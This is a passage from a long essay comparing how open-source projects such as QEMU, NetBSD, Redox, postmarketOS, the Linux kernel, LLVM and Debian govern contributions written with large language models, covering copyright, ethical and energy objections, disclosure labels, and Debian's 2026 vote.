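American law is clearer on who owns a model's output. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that copyright requires a human author, and that with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the output to make them its author. A person can own what they add to the output, including creative changes and the way they select and arrange its parts. The Office decides this case by case.

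In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. Stephen Thaler had applied for copyright in a picture and named a machine as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Because Thaler claimed no human author, the ruling is a weak guide to ordinary programming with a language model, in which a person writes instructions, rejects several attempts and edits the last one. It is still uncertain how much of that work a person must do for the code to qualify.

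Copyright law differs in other countries. Since 1988, British law has treated the person who arranges for a computer-generated work to be created as its author, although the government has consulted on removing this rule. In 2023, a Beijing court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture because the user had made creative choices in the prompts and settings. The same LLM-written function could therefore have a copyright owner in one country and none in another, which is awkward for a project with contributors and users in many countries.

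If nobody owns the function, nobody can sue the project for using it, and open-source projects already include public-domain code. But the project can't enforce its licence on that function. This matters for QEMU, which is mainly under the GPL, because the GPL's requirement to share source code rests on copyright and wouldn't apply to a part that nobody owns. One function makes little difference, but if LLMs had written most of a large component, a company might be able to take it and keep its changes secret.

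### Leaving responsibility with the contributor

The OpenInfra Foundation, which hosts open-source software for data centres, and coreboot allow AI-generated code and hold the contributor responsible for it, as with any other code. There is a good practical case for this, because projects already handle the risk that a person copied code by hand by trusting contributors and removing copied code later.

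QEMU and OpenInfra agree that contributors are responsible for what they submit. When QEMU was drafting its exceptions, Bonzini, in *[RFC PATCH 3/4] docs/code-provenance*, borrowed OpenInfra's sentence that a sign-off covers the entire submission, including parts that AI tools generated. They disagreed about whether a contributor who used an LLM knows enough to sign. Someone who writes a function from scratch knows that they didn't copy it, but someone who got it from an LLM is guessing, and taking responsibility doesn't make the guess better informed. A volunteer who guesses wrong may also be unable to pay for a legal dispute, so the project could still have a problem even if the contributor is responsible.

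But if the measured rates are roughly correct, the volunteer's guess would usually be right, particularly for a short patch. People also remember code they have read and sometimes reproduce it without noticing, yet nobody seems to demand certainty from them. Requiring it would exclude many experienced programmers, so QEMU's original ban makes sense only if LLMs copy considerably more often than people do, or in ways that are harder to notice. The studies above don't compare LLMs with people.

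In June 2026, the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that helps free-software projects and enforces the GPL, took a position between these. Its staff and volunteers published *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions* (FOSS is free and open-source software). According to Linuxiac's *Software Freedom Conservancy Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Code*, people should review, understand and disclose AI-assisted work. The Conservancy also advises against using LLMs so much that one's skills decline. The blog post *Best practices for LLMs and open-source contributions* (2026) quotes its reasoning that the systems help most when a very experienced developer writes the prompts.

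Its most disputed line was that projects "should not shun contributors who choose to use LLM-gen-AI systems". Critics mocked it in replies to the Software Freedom Conservancy's announcement on social media. The developer behind blog.liw.fi, who counted 14 recommendations, found them better than other people's reactions had suggested, but was still disappointed. A project can arguably follow this advice and still reject LLM-written patches, since refusing a patch doesn't mean shunning the person. Redox's policy may be compatible with the advice, because Redox closes a labelled patch without banning its author. Still, the Conservancy preferred disclosure to a ban, though it might have been expected to recommend a ban because much of its work depends on enforceable copyright.

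### NetBSD's presumption

Since May 2024, NetBSD, a Unix-like operating system, has restricted LLM-generated code without banning it outright. Its guidelines describe such code as "presumed to be tainted", meaning that the developers assume its licence is unsuitable or unknown. Nobody may add it without written approval from the core group, which leads the project.

LLM-written code can stay in coreboot until somebody shows that it infringes their rights. NetBSD presumes that such code is unsafe, so a developer who wants to add it first has to persuade the core group otherwise. The developer might have used a model with known training data, for example, or asked for a table of numbers that no copyright could cover. QEMU's process for exceptions was similar, except that the whole mailing list discussed the case and QEMU would then list the exception in its policy.

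NetBSD's approach has two advantages over Redox's rule. It gives a reason, so developers can judge an unusual case, and it lets the core group approve something obviously harmless. But approval takes the group's time, and a volunteer may not bother to ask about a ten-line fix. Veloren, an online game written in Rust, uses almost the same wording, but Open Source Says No records it without the exception, so there the presumption works as an ordinary ban.

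NetBSD's licence is about as permissive as Redox's, so provenance matters to permissively licensed projects as well as GPL ones. Companies that put permissively licensed code in closed products want to know that the project had the right to offer it.

### Code that is already inside

A rule about new submissions doesn't cover code that a project has already merged. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security, gives every user tmux, the program that Redox's volunteers ported in April, as part of its base system. A dispute followed when AI-written tmux code was merged into OpenBSD. For a program as widely used as tmux, a project in this position has no attractive option. It can keep the code and accept the uncertainty, go back to an older version and lose later bug fixes, or maintain its own version.

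In October 2026, ALVR's developers decided to delete or rewrite the parts of its code that an AI had written. ALVR sends virtual-reality games from a computer to a headset. Deleting a feature is quick if no other code depends on it. Otherwise the developers have to replace it, and somebody who rewrites a function with the old version open may reproduce the expression that caused the concern. A safer but much slower method is for one person to describe what the function has to do and another, who hasn't seen the old code, to write it.

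The developers also have to find the AI-written parts first, which QEMU's new rule makes easier by asking contributors to label them. Even years later, a search for "AI-used-for:" will find the changes whose authors were honest about using AI. People who break a ban leave no such record. However, if the final rule follows Bonzini's draft on this point, contributors don't have to name the model. If one model turned out to copy GPL code often, QEMU's developers would have to check the code from every model.

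Labels also help when code has to be removed. A 15-line bug fix takes minutes to replace, but a driver framework that 40 other files use might take months, and the project may discover the problem only after other software has come to depend on it. Bonzini's draft used this difference to decide where to allow LLMs. A project could use it just as well to decide which old AI-written code to replace first.

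### The same argument applied to Redox

The case against LLM-written code is stronger in one respect under Redox's certificate of origin than under the DCO, because Redox contributors claim to own their changes, not just to have the right to submit them. Suppose a volunteer in the United States has an agent write a function for relibc from a short prompt. Even if the function is new and the volunteer understands every line, the volunteer probably doesn't own it, so the claim of ownership is probably false. The ban on LLM-written code prevents such false claims. Redox could also have prevented them by asking contributors to certify only that they have the right to submit their changes.

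Losing ownership would matter less to Redox than to QEMU, because Redox's MIT licence already lets companies keep their changes secret. If nobody owns a function, companies can also leave out the copyright notice, but few people would mind that very much.

Copying is a more serious problem. If an LLM reproduces a passage from the Linux kernel in a contribution to Redox, every company that has put Redox in a closed product may be violating the GPL. A GPL project like QEMU can at least use other people's GPL code if the licence versions are compatible and it credits them. Redox's contributors write drivers and system functions that Linux also has, so they have more reason to worry about copying than people writing an unusual game. Even a model trained only on MIT-licensed code might reproduce somebody's function without the notice the licence requires.

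These concerns would justify Redox in refusing a large LLM-written driver, but they hardly justify refusing a one-line correction, which contains almost nothing anyone could own, and they justify refusing a translated bug report even less. QEMU's developers had the strongest copyright argument of any project discussed so far, yet in September 2026 they still accepted LLM-written bug reports. When they restricted these reports in December, they were already relaxing the rule on code.

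Uncertainty about the law also does not support a policy that is "not open to discussion". Berrangé proposed QEMU's ban as a temporary measure, and the adopted text allowed for changes as the law became clearer. Redox has no process for exceptions and no plan to review its rule. If copyright was the developers' main worry, it is odd that they made no allowance for changing the rule after a court decision.

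## AerynOS and postmarketOS: bans on ethical grounds

AerynOS and postmarketOS are Linux distributions, complete operating systems built around the Linux kernel. Their developers refuse LLM-written work partly because they think companies build and run the models in harmful ways. No court ruling would settle that objection, whereas QEMU's developers relaxed their ban partly because the legal risk had come to look acceptable.

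### What the two projects forbid

AerynOS is an experimental system in alpha. Borisov's *AerynOS Blocks LLM Use, Citing Ethical Training Data and Environmental Costs* reports that its developers announced their policy on Reddit early in 2026 and gave four reasons. They object to how companies gather training data and to the electricity and water used to build and run LLMs. They also worry that LLM-generated content could lower the project's quality and could violate copyright, which was QEMU's reason. The ban covers code, documentation, issues and artwork, so it clearly rules out AI-generated wallpaper, which Redox's wording may allow.

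Contributors to AerynOS may still use an LLM to translate issues and comments into English, and the developers will consider other exceptions for accessibility. The developers discourage users from asking a chatbot instead of reading the documentation. They may also ignore a support request that cites an LLM's wrong answer, because they don't want to trace a chatbot's mistakes before they can help.

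postmarketOS puts Linux on phones and other mobile devices. It became Nura in late September 2026, after spending a year and a half on the choice of a name, according to Rudra (2026), in *postmarketOS is No More, At Least Under That Name*. An older version of postmarketOS's *AI Policy* only advised "strongly" against LLMs. The developers wrote that these tools often failed to produce correct output and drained reviewers' limited time, and put their ethical objections after that. Someone who submitted good LLM-written code broke no rule.

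The postmarketOS developers discussed generative AI at a hackathon after FOSDEM, a free-software conference, in early 2026. Their document on generative AI explained why it was "misaligned with the project values" but didn't forbid it, as they acknowledged in *postmarketOS FOSDEM 2026 and hackathon recap* (2026). They also found the document too long. On 26 February, postmarketOS (2026) announced a shorter policy that explicitly forbade generative AI.

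The newer version of postmarketOS's *AI Policy* prohibits contributors from submitting anything that generative AI created "fully or in part", and prohibits community members from recommending such tools to each other for solving problems with postmarketOS. People who keep breaking either rule risk a warning or a temporary or permanent ban. The policy now gives its ethical reasons first. The developers also dropped their statement that LLMs often get things wrong, and instead blame the people who use them for not understanding or testing the result. The AerynOS and postmarketOS bans were both still in force when Gloor checked on 30 November.

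### Consent to training

Neither project spells out every step of its argument about training data, but it needs roughly these premises:

1. Companies train LLMs on people's work, usually without asking or paying them.
2. This wrongs the people who made the work.
3. A project that accepts an LLM's output benefits from the wrong and helps to continue it.
4. A project should do neither.

The conclusion is that the project should refuse the output.

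Whether training a model on a programmer's code wrongs that programmer depends partly on what they had already allowed. Someone who chose the permissive MIT licence has less to complain about than someone who chose the GPL. SourceHut (2026), a service that hosts code for free-software projects, accuses companies of disregarding licences and authors' wishes, then "charging rent" for what their proprietary models produce, while giving little back. No person can read most of the world's public code and then sell what they learned to millions of customers, which weakens the reply that people also learn from other people's code and owe its authors nothing for it.

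The weakest step is the claim that accepting a patch helps to continue the wrong. By the time a maintainer sees the patch, the volunteer has already paid for the model or used it for free, and closing the merge request returns nothing to the authors. But the project would still benefit from the patch, much as someone who is given a stolen bicycle benefits without paying the thief.

The argument about consent wouldn't apply to a model trained only on data from people who had agreed to that use. The postmarketOS developers write that consent is "usually" missing, which allows for the possibility of such a model, but their ban makes no exception for it.

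They also object that companies' programs for collecting training data often overload open-source projects' servers. Defending against these programs makes running a server more expensive and complicated for everyone, including volunteers who don't use LLMs.

### Labour

postmarketOS's developers make two arguments about labour. One concerns the people who help to build the models. If companies rely on "heavily exploited workers" for this, and if accepting the models' output supports those companies, then a project that opposes exploitation should refuse the output. A critic can answer that people also mine the minerals for phones and assemble them in bad conditions, and postmarketOS couldn't exist without phones. But Nura describes its mission as extending the life of consumer electronics, so if the project succeeds, people should need fewer new phones.

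The other argument is about people who may lose their jobs. Employers use LLMs to justify layoffs, and a project that treats LLM-written code as normal makes those layoffs a little easier to justify, so a project that cares about workers shouldn't treat it as normal. This argument is harder to apply to volunteers, because nobody loses a salary when a volunteer has an agent write a driver that no company was going to pay for.

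Jordan Petridis, who contributes to the desktop environment GNOME, makes an argument against reviewing chatbot output that suits volunteers better. *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want* (Petridis, 2026), a personal proposal, describes doing this work in one's free time as free labour for a handful of corporations, and Petridis doubts that it will attract talented young people. Soller complained that the same work took up his team's time at COSMIC. Petridis objects that it is unfair, which would still apply if the team had time to spare.

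### Energy for a coding task

The energy argument starts from the claim that building and running LLMs takes an unreasonable amount of energy and water. If accepting LLM-written contributions adds to that use, and a project should avoid adding to it where it can, then the project should refuse those contributions.

A coding agent uses far more water and electricity than a single chatbot prompt, because it calls the model repeatedly, and each time the model processes everything the agent has read and done so far. The amounts for a chatbot prompt are small. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) put the water use of a median text prompt to Google's Gemini at 0.26 millilitres, about five drops. The prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, less than watching television for nine seconds, as Zeke Hausfather notes in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use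 of agentic AI*.

*Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, covering 752 tasks. The models re-read about 260 stored tokens (words or pieces of words) for every one they wrote. The researchers estimated that the tasks took about 250 kilowatt-hours in total, or a third of a kilowatt-hour each, which is well over a thousand times the figure for a Gemini prompt.

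However, the researchers modelled the energy from token counts and estimates of the models' sizes, which Anthropic keeps secret, rather than metering the computers. EcoLogits, an existing method that ignores re-reading, gives about 10 kilowatt-hours for the same work, and nobody has checked either method against metered energy for conversations this long. The researchers' estimate also leaves out network traffic, the engineer's own computer, idle servers and training. Leaving out training matters here because postmarketOS also objects to the energy needed to build the models. Asahi Linux, which brings Linux to Apple's computers and has its own ban, considers training a bigger drain on resources than use.

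Hausfather's estimate, based on his own work, is in the same range. Over eight weeks, his 1,138 prompts to Claude Code used about 170 kilowatt-hours, or 150 watt-hours each, with a plausible range of 60 to 290. Some of the engineer's tasks needed more than one prompt, so the engineer's average was about 250 watt-hours per prompt. Small models use much less. In *AgentStop* (2026), a small open model used about 3 watt-hours on each coding task it failed.

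If each of the 55 people whose patches postmarketOS credited in February had an agent write one patch a month, at a third of a kilowatt-hour per patch, the agents would use about 220 kilowatt-hours a year. That is less than a third of what a typical electric clothes dryer uses. If each patch took ten tasks instead of one, the agents would use nearly as much as three dryers.

Writing code by hand takes electricity too. A 50-watt laptop uses a third of a kilowatt-hour in less than seven hours, so an agent that saves a volunteer a long day at the keyboard might save energy, if one ignores the energy used for training. Agents could also help postmarketOS's volunteers support phones that people would otherwise replace. If enough people kept their phones, making fewer new ones might save more energy than the agents used.

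### What a refusal changes

By the time a patch reaches a maintainer, the agent has already used the electricity, so closing the merge request saves none of it. The ban saves energy only if it dissuades someone from running the agent. It has even less effect on training, because companies plan new models for millions of customers and 55 contributors will hardly change those plans. Hausfather writes that restraint by the few heavy users "is not going to bend any curves", and expects more from clean power, which would cut the emissions from his own use by roughly 90%.

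Many small refusals can add up to cost a company money, as they do in a boycott, but a rule about submissions doesn't stop anyone from paying for a subscription and using it elsewhere.

Refusing patches does little to reduce harm, but it makes more sense as non-participation. postmarketOS's developers say they "do not want to perpetuate" these harms, "even if only indirectly". Similarly, a vegetarian who declines a meat dish at a party usually knows that this won't save the animal. Petridis thinks the point of such policies is to shape social norms, and admits that nobody can enforce the policies. A norm might still change what people do over time, but nobody has measured that yet.

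postmarketOS's rule against recommending AI tools could prevent more AI use than its rule against AI-written patches, because someone who tells a newcomer to ask a chatbot may start a habit that lasts for years. If using these tools is harmful, encouraging others to use them spreads the harm, so it is consistent for postmarketOS to discourage such recommendations in its chat rooms. However, members then have to withhold some useful advice.

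postmarketOS can't completely avoid AI-written code, because it runs on the Linux kernel, which contains some. But refusing to take part can be legitimate without having a measurable effect. Volunteers aren't obliged to review anyone's work, and they may choose what to take part in, just as they may decline to port a program they dislike. A better objection is that their decision also affects people who had no say in it.

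### People who rely on AI

A ban inconveniences most contributors, but it may exclude someone who writes little English or can't type for long. AerynOS's exception for translation solves the language problem. Adélie Linux's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* has a "small carve-out" for translation and accessibility, as long as contributors disclose the AI's role. postmarketOS, like Redox, has no exception for either group.

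The exceptions are hard to reconcile with the argument about training data, because a translation may come from the same model as a piece of code. They fit the energy argument much better. If translating a bug report takes about as much electricity as one Gemini prompt, a coding task takes more than a thousand times as much. AerynOS's developers evidently weigh the harm against what a contributor would lose.

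A project whose ban has no exceptions can reply that people contributed in imperfect English long before LLMs, and that other volunteers can help with the wording. This reply is less convincing when the contributor can't type. postmarketOS's ban covers what generative AI "created", so it arguably still allows dictation software that only turns speech into text, but it rules out an agent that writes a function from a short spoken request.

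NLnet (2026), the foundation that sponsors Redox's work on virtual machines, has a strict AI policy with an exception. It stopped accepting AI-written grant proposals in October but still allows AI for accessibility needs. It also confines LLMs to "read-only" use in the projects it funds. NLnet says it is protecting itself from an "avalanche" of weak proposals, not making an ethical point. The rules apply to calls with later deadlines, so they presumably don't affect Redox's existing grant.

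### Why better models don't answer these objections

A better model is more likely to write a patch worth reviewing, which weakens any objection based on quality. But that doesn't mean the people whose work went into the model have consented, or that conditions have improved for the workers who helped to build it. The argument about layoffs may even get stronger, because employers can replace more people with a more capable model. Greater efficiency hasn't settled the energy question either. According to Hausfather, AI chips now do about 150 times as much computation per unit of energy as in 2016, but so far this hasn't reduced AI's total energy use.

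These objections would weaken if companies changed how they operate, for example by paying authors, treating workers better and running data centres on clean power. Meanwhile, as models improve, projects give up more by acting on the objections. A project that refused LLM-written patches in 2024 probably lost little good code, but one that refuses them now may be turning down a working driver.

Redox's published rule contains no ethical argument. The ban's breadth isn't evidence of an ethical motive, since COSMIC adopted a similar ban to save reviewers' time. Some of Redox's developers may share postmarketOS's objections, but a claim that they do would need another source.

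## Linux and the majority: AI-written code allowed on conditions

AerynOS and postmarketOS refuse AI-written work, but both run on the Linux kernel, which accepts it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still makes the final decision on what goes into it, merged the kernel's rule on AI-written code on 10 February 2026, according to *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst*. Redox adopted its ban about a month later. The kernel's rule holds a person responsible for every change. It also required contributors to label AI help until kernel developers dropped the label in October.

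### What a contributor to the kernel has to do

Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, pressed for a written rule at the Maintainers Summit in late 2025. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that the maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for each patch, that contributors should disclose their tools, and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome. In January, Dave Hansen of Intel and Lorenzo Stoakes of Oracle were still arguing about how aggressive the policy should be, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code*. The rule came out with Linux 7.0 in April.

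*AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, requires the person who submits a patch to review all AI-generated code and check that its licence is compatible with the kernel's, GPL version 2. That person then adds a sign-off and takes full responsibility for the patch. An agent must never add the sign-off, because only a human can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Agents often write the whole commit message, so without this rule a patch could include a certification that no person had made.

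Finally, contributors had to disclose their use of AI by adding a line beginning "Assisted-by:" with the name of the agent and the version of the model. The documentation's example was Claude 3 Opus.

A companion document in the Linux kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, settles several cases that Redox leaves open. Contributors needn't mention a tool that corrected their spelling, completed a variable's name or filled in a trivial pattern. They should disclose a function that a chatbot wrote, a file that an agent wrote and they cleaned up by hand, and a description that software translated from another language. If most of the code came from a few prompts, the developers want to see the prompts. When in doubt, contributors should disclose. The volunteer in the earlier example, who accepted five lines from Copilot, would probably have to disclose them in Linux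 too, but the patch wouldn't automatically be rejected for it.

It could still get the patch rejected, though. The guidelines let each maintainer decide how to treat AI-generated work. A maintainer may review it like any other patch, ask for extra tests, put it at the back of the queue, or refuse it outright. Some suggest a better prompt instead of correcting the code. So AI-generated work may in effect be banned in some parts of the kernel but not others.

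### Why the label failed

Torvalds never wanted a separate rule for AI. In a November 2025 email, he argued that kernel developers had long used tools that change code, and that contributors should simply describe any such tool and how they had used it (Torvalds, 2025).

However, Corbet (2026), who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled two practical purposes for the label in an email on 1 July. Developers could use it to find the commits a model had contributed to if a court ruled against that model on copyright grounds, or if the model turned out to have often introduced a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet was unsure whether the label would ever prove useful for either purpose.

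The next day, Layton (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation*, proposed dropping the requirement. Jeff Layton, another kernel developer, wrote that not everyone followed it, it gave AI companies free advertising, and nobody had made clear why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, replied, "Then let's move to get people to follow it" (quoted in Koolstra, 2026). He only wanted a signal that somebody had used an LLM and didn't care about the model's name.

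The developers first tried a compromise, a change by Christian Brauner that reduced the label to "Assisted-by: LLM". This removed the advertising but also most of the label's value for tracing, because a search would now find every model's work. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* was nervous about applying it without a consensus, and mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the labels from patches before accepting them. Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested listing what the LLM had done, such as design or tests, which would have given reviewers more information than the model's name. The short form was in the kernel documentation by September, without Ryabitsev's addition.

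It lasted only a few weeks. On 8 October, maintainers at that year's summit in Prague decided to remove the label. Levin, who had pressed for the written rule a year earlier, proposed the change that would delete this part of it. Levin's figures showed that about 10% of 18,533 commits in the nearly finished Linux 7.3 had the label, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), although developers believed AI use was much more widespread. Many contributors hadn't heard of the requirement, and others ignored it on purpose. Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind and supported the removal.

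These figures cast doubt on disclosure rules in general. Redox's ban gives contributors an obvious reason to hide AI use. In Linux, disclosing it usually had much milder consequences, yet people still left off the label. If AI had helped with 30% of the commits (an invented figure), two-thirds of those commits would have had no label, and a reviewer who assumed an unlabelled patch was handwritten would often have been wrong.

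Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, had suggested to Layton in July that the documentation should still mention disclosure even if the label was dropped. In October he argued that the project needed clear expectations even if some contributors ignored them. Redox's defenders say much the same about the ban. Torvalds replied that the kernel wouldn't have "stupid rules" against using tools for particular jobs, and sarcastically suggested that developers should also give up compilers to prove that they understood their programs. But Pinchart was asking for clear expectations about AI, which need not include a ban. The comparison with compilers is also imperfect, because programmers trust compilers to translate correctly and don't review their output line by line, whereas kernel maintainers have to review code written by an LLM.

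### What is left of disclosure in Linux

By November, the developers had removed the section on the label from the kernel's documentation. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) overstates the change, because the developers kept the general guidelines on tools, which still ask contributors to be open about what they used. Maintainers want to know how a patch came about, according to an LWN passage quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a personal blog post. They agreed that this information needn't go into the permanent record of changes, and someone suggested putting it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches.

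A reviewer can read a cover letter as easily as a label, but the cover letter is less useful years later, because anyone looking for AI-written code would have to search the mailing list archives instead of the code's history. LPAR objects that when serious defects appear, nobody will readily be able to tell whether an LLM introduced them. The criticism is fair, although labelling only some of the AI-written commits would have been unreliable too.

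LPAR also warns that companies could make Linux closed-source, because nobody can enforce the GPL on code without an owner and nobody will know which parts of the kernel lack one. This overstates the risk to the current kernel, because people wrote most of it before LLMs existed and keep the copyright in their work. The risk would become more serious if agents came to write most of the kernel.

In October, Torvalds publicly tested the rule by having the coding agent Claude Code write ten patches to stop processors from slowing each other down when many of them read the same file. Several developers had tried to solve this problem before, with mixed results. According to Slashdot, the agent wrote the code, the tests and the first documentation under Torvalds's direction, and Torvalds ran the benchmarks himself. An artificial test ran 23 times faster, though Torvalds warned that no real workload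 would gain as much.

Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, and raised concerns about how the patches affected the freeing of memory. Torvalds handed the work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same problem before. Few people know the kernel better than Torvalds, so having a competent person direct the agent evidently wasn't enough to prevent mistakes. But the other developers' review caught the race condition, and the project got a promising start on an old problem. Under Redox's rule, a maintainer would have closed the patches unread.

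Linus Torvalds credited AI fixes with most of the progress in a recent Linux kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. In BPF, the part of Linux that lets small programs run safely inside the kernel, AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports. This is encouraging for maintainers, who have to do all the work when a report comes without a fix.

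### LLVM's test of a worthwhile contribution

LLVM is a collection of software for building compilers. Rust's compiler uses it to produce machine code, so Redox depends on it too. LLVM's developers saw more "nuisance contributions" written with LLMs during 2025, as they explain in LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. They had always received some bad contributions and managed without a formal rule, but they have now adopted one, which they call "human in the loop".

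LLVM's policy lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything an LLM wrote before they ask anyone else to. The contributor is always the author and must be able to answer questions about the work. *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code*, from It's FOSS, reports that contributors must also name the tool. LLVM also bars software from posting reviews on its own, so the policy protects contributors as well as maintainers from unchecked text.

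LLVM's developers call a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than the contribution is worth to the project. This is the same comparison as in the calculation for COSMIC, but LLVM asks the contributor to make it first. Contributors should be confident that a review would be a good use of maintainers' scarce time. They can judge this better than a stranger can, because they know how carefully they checked the code. But the people who submit the worst patches are often the least able to tell that they are bad. LLVM therefore has newcomers start with small changes that they can fully understand.

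Judging patches by whether they are extractive fits the problem Soller described at COSMIC better than banning LLMs does, because a handwritten patch can be extractive too and an AI-written one needn't be. It is harder to apply, however, because an LLVM maintainer has to read enough of the patch, or ask enough questions, to decide that it isn't worth reading further, while a Redox maintainer can close a merge request after seeing a label. LLVM's rule therefore saves less time per bad patch, but the project can keep the good ones.

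LLVM does ban AI from one kind of work, fixing problems labelled "good first issue". These are rarely urgent, and the developers leave them for newcomers to learn from, so an agent that fixes one "squanders the learning opportunity". Redox used the same label in its older contribution guide. If Redox's developers mainly want to train future maintainers, a ban this narrow would serve that aim and still let an experienced contributor use an agent to write a driver.

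### Debian's delay and its vote

Debian, one of the oldest Linux distributions, took more than two years to reach a decision. Its members discussed an AI policy in 2024, after Gentoo had banned AI-generated contributions, but dropped the matter. Russ Allbery, a long-standing developer, called Gentoo's ban unenforceable, according to LWN's *Debian dismisses AI-contributions policy*. He also pointed out that any copyright problem would reach Debian through upstream projects anyway, since its volunteers mostly package other people's software.

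Lucas Nussbaum reopened Debian's debate in mid-February 2026 with a draft resolution on whether to accept AI-assisted work. By March the discussion had mostly died down without a formal proposal, according to LWN's *Debian decides not to decide on AI-generated contributions*. Debian had no common rule when Redox adopted its ban, so whoever was responsible for a package decided whether to accept AI-written changes to it.

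The postponement ended in the summer. Debian's developers began debating on 23 July, considered eight proposals and voted in the second half of August, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). Matthias Geiger proposed the strictest, a ban written into Debian's Social Contract, the founding document that sets out its duties to users. Geiger argued that the legal status of AI-written code was too unclear for a project with strict licensing rules, and that packages written by an LLM would mix conventions from different decades. Geiger also argued that newcomers who relied on LLMs wouldn't learn enough to replace developers who burned out, and blamed AI companies' data collection for making parts of Debian's infrastructure unreachable.

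Nussbaum's proposal allowed AI-assisted work if contributors disclosed the use of AI. Marc Haber's proposal, which won, treats AI like any other tool. Contributors must understand, review and test what they submit, and they remain responsible for its quality and licence. Debian encourages them to disclose AI use but doesn't require it.

Voters ranked the proposals and a ninth option, "none of the above". The winner is the proposal that beats every other one in a head-to-head count.

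| Proposal | Against "none of the above" | Against the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in the Social Contract | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| Allow, with disclosure and other conditions | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| Reject LLMs as far as practical | 176–230 | 127–272 |
| Accept for Debian's own work, with labels | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| Responsible use, voluntary disclosure (winner) | 281–126 | – |
| Caution: avoid where practical | 276–133 | 130–210 |
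| Ban AI output, allow AI as an aid | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| Avoid LLMs because of the climate | 225–176 | 154–244 |

The first proposal needed three votes in favour for each one against, because it would have changed the Social Contract, but it didn't get even a simple majority. Gard Spreemann's proposal, the closest to Redox's rule, would have excluded AI output from direct contributions but let people use AI to research, analyse or criticise. A narrow majority preferred this to no decision, though far more people preferred Haber's text to Spreemann's.

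The results also show that the developers were divided about disclosure. Haber's proposal beat Nussbaum's by 55 votes, its smallest lead over any rival. The two proposals differ in other ways, so the margin doesn't reflect views on disclosure alone, but Debian adopted a weaker disclosure rule than three other proposals contained. Only about 400 of the 1,045 developers voted. The rest may have been content with any result, or too busy to read eight proposals.

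The vote changed little in daily work. Reviewers still have to judge a contribution from the change itself, as Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* notes. Contributors now know they may use an LLM, which was uncertain in March. Haber's text also allows Debian to revise its position without another vote, whereas Geiger's would have put the ban in a document that takes a three-to-one majority to change.

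### How common bans are

Linux, LLVM and Debian are large and influential, but three examples can't establish what most projects do, so two surveys help give a rough idea. The analyst firm RedMonk looked at 87 organisations (it also gives the total as 86) and found that 72, or about 83%, had a formal AI policy. The Consensus, an online publication, examined 112 projects in March 2026 and found AI-assisted commits in 70 (63%) and bans in four (just under 4%).

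The percentages differ because they measure different things. RedMonk's 83% is the share of organisations with a written AI policy, whether it forbids AI or welcomes it, and one organisation may set the policy for hundreds of projects. RedMonk must have looked mainly at organisations with a reason to have a policy, since the share is so high and many small projects have no written rules. The Consensus counted projects and looked for AI in their commits, so a project with no policy could appear in its results as a user of AI.

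Projects without visible AI use don't necessarily ban it. The survey found no AI-assisted commits in 42 projects, at least 38 of which had no ban. Some of their contributors may have used AI without labeling it, as many did in Linux.

Neither survey can establish what share of all open-source projects have bans, because there is no complete list of projects to draw a fair sample from. Even if The Consensus had picked its projects at random, four bans in 112 would be consistent with a true share between about 1% and 9%. Its survey is good evidence that bans were rare among the projects it chose, but weaker evidence that most projects allow AI on conditions like those in Linux, since many have presumably never set any conditions and just judge each patch individually.

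Open Source Says No is more recent and much more detailed, but it includes only projects that restrict AI, so it can't show what share of all projects do so. Growth in the list doesn't prove that bans are becoming more common either, because people may be reporting more of the old ones. The list also groups Redox's rule with Meilisearch's, which applies only to outsiders, and pdfcpu's, which covers only work that AI substantially created. Some entries go out of date. QEMU's ban was on the list in October, but its developers had relaxed it by early December.

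That autumn, QEMU's developers introduced a label for AI-written changes just after Linux's developers had abandoned theirs. QEMU is much smaller, so its maintainers may find it easier to remind contributors to use the label. Without reminders, some AI-written changes will probably go unlabeled, as they did in Linux.

### One driver fix under both rules

Suppose a laptop's Linux and Redox network drivers both stop receiving data whenever a buffer fills up. The owner has a coding agent fix them.

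When fixing a bug in Linux, the agent has to follow the kernel's procedure. It reads the documentation, writes a small program that triggers the fault, writes the fix, and confirms that the fault is gone and that the build produces no new warnings. It also has to report anything it couldn't test. Then it drafts the description and looks up the responsible maintainers, but it must not send anything. The developers insist on testing because, according to the kernel documentation, maintainers "waste too much time" on unverified reports.

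The owner now tests the fix on the laptop, reads every line, and checks the licence. If these checks pass, the owner adds a sign-off, explains in the cover letter what the agent did, and emails the patch to a maintainer. The maintainer may refuse the patch because an AI wrote it, but will more likely read it and ask the owner a question or two. If the answers are good, the maintainer adds another sign-off and passes the fix on towards Torvalds. If the fix later breaks something, the owner is still formally responsible, though the maintainer will probably repair it.

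For Redox, the agent and the owner do the same work and test the fix just as carefully. The owner opens a merge request labeled as AI-written. A maintainer sees the label and closes the request, which takes perhaps a minute. Nobody at Redox reads the fix.

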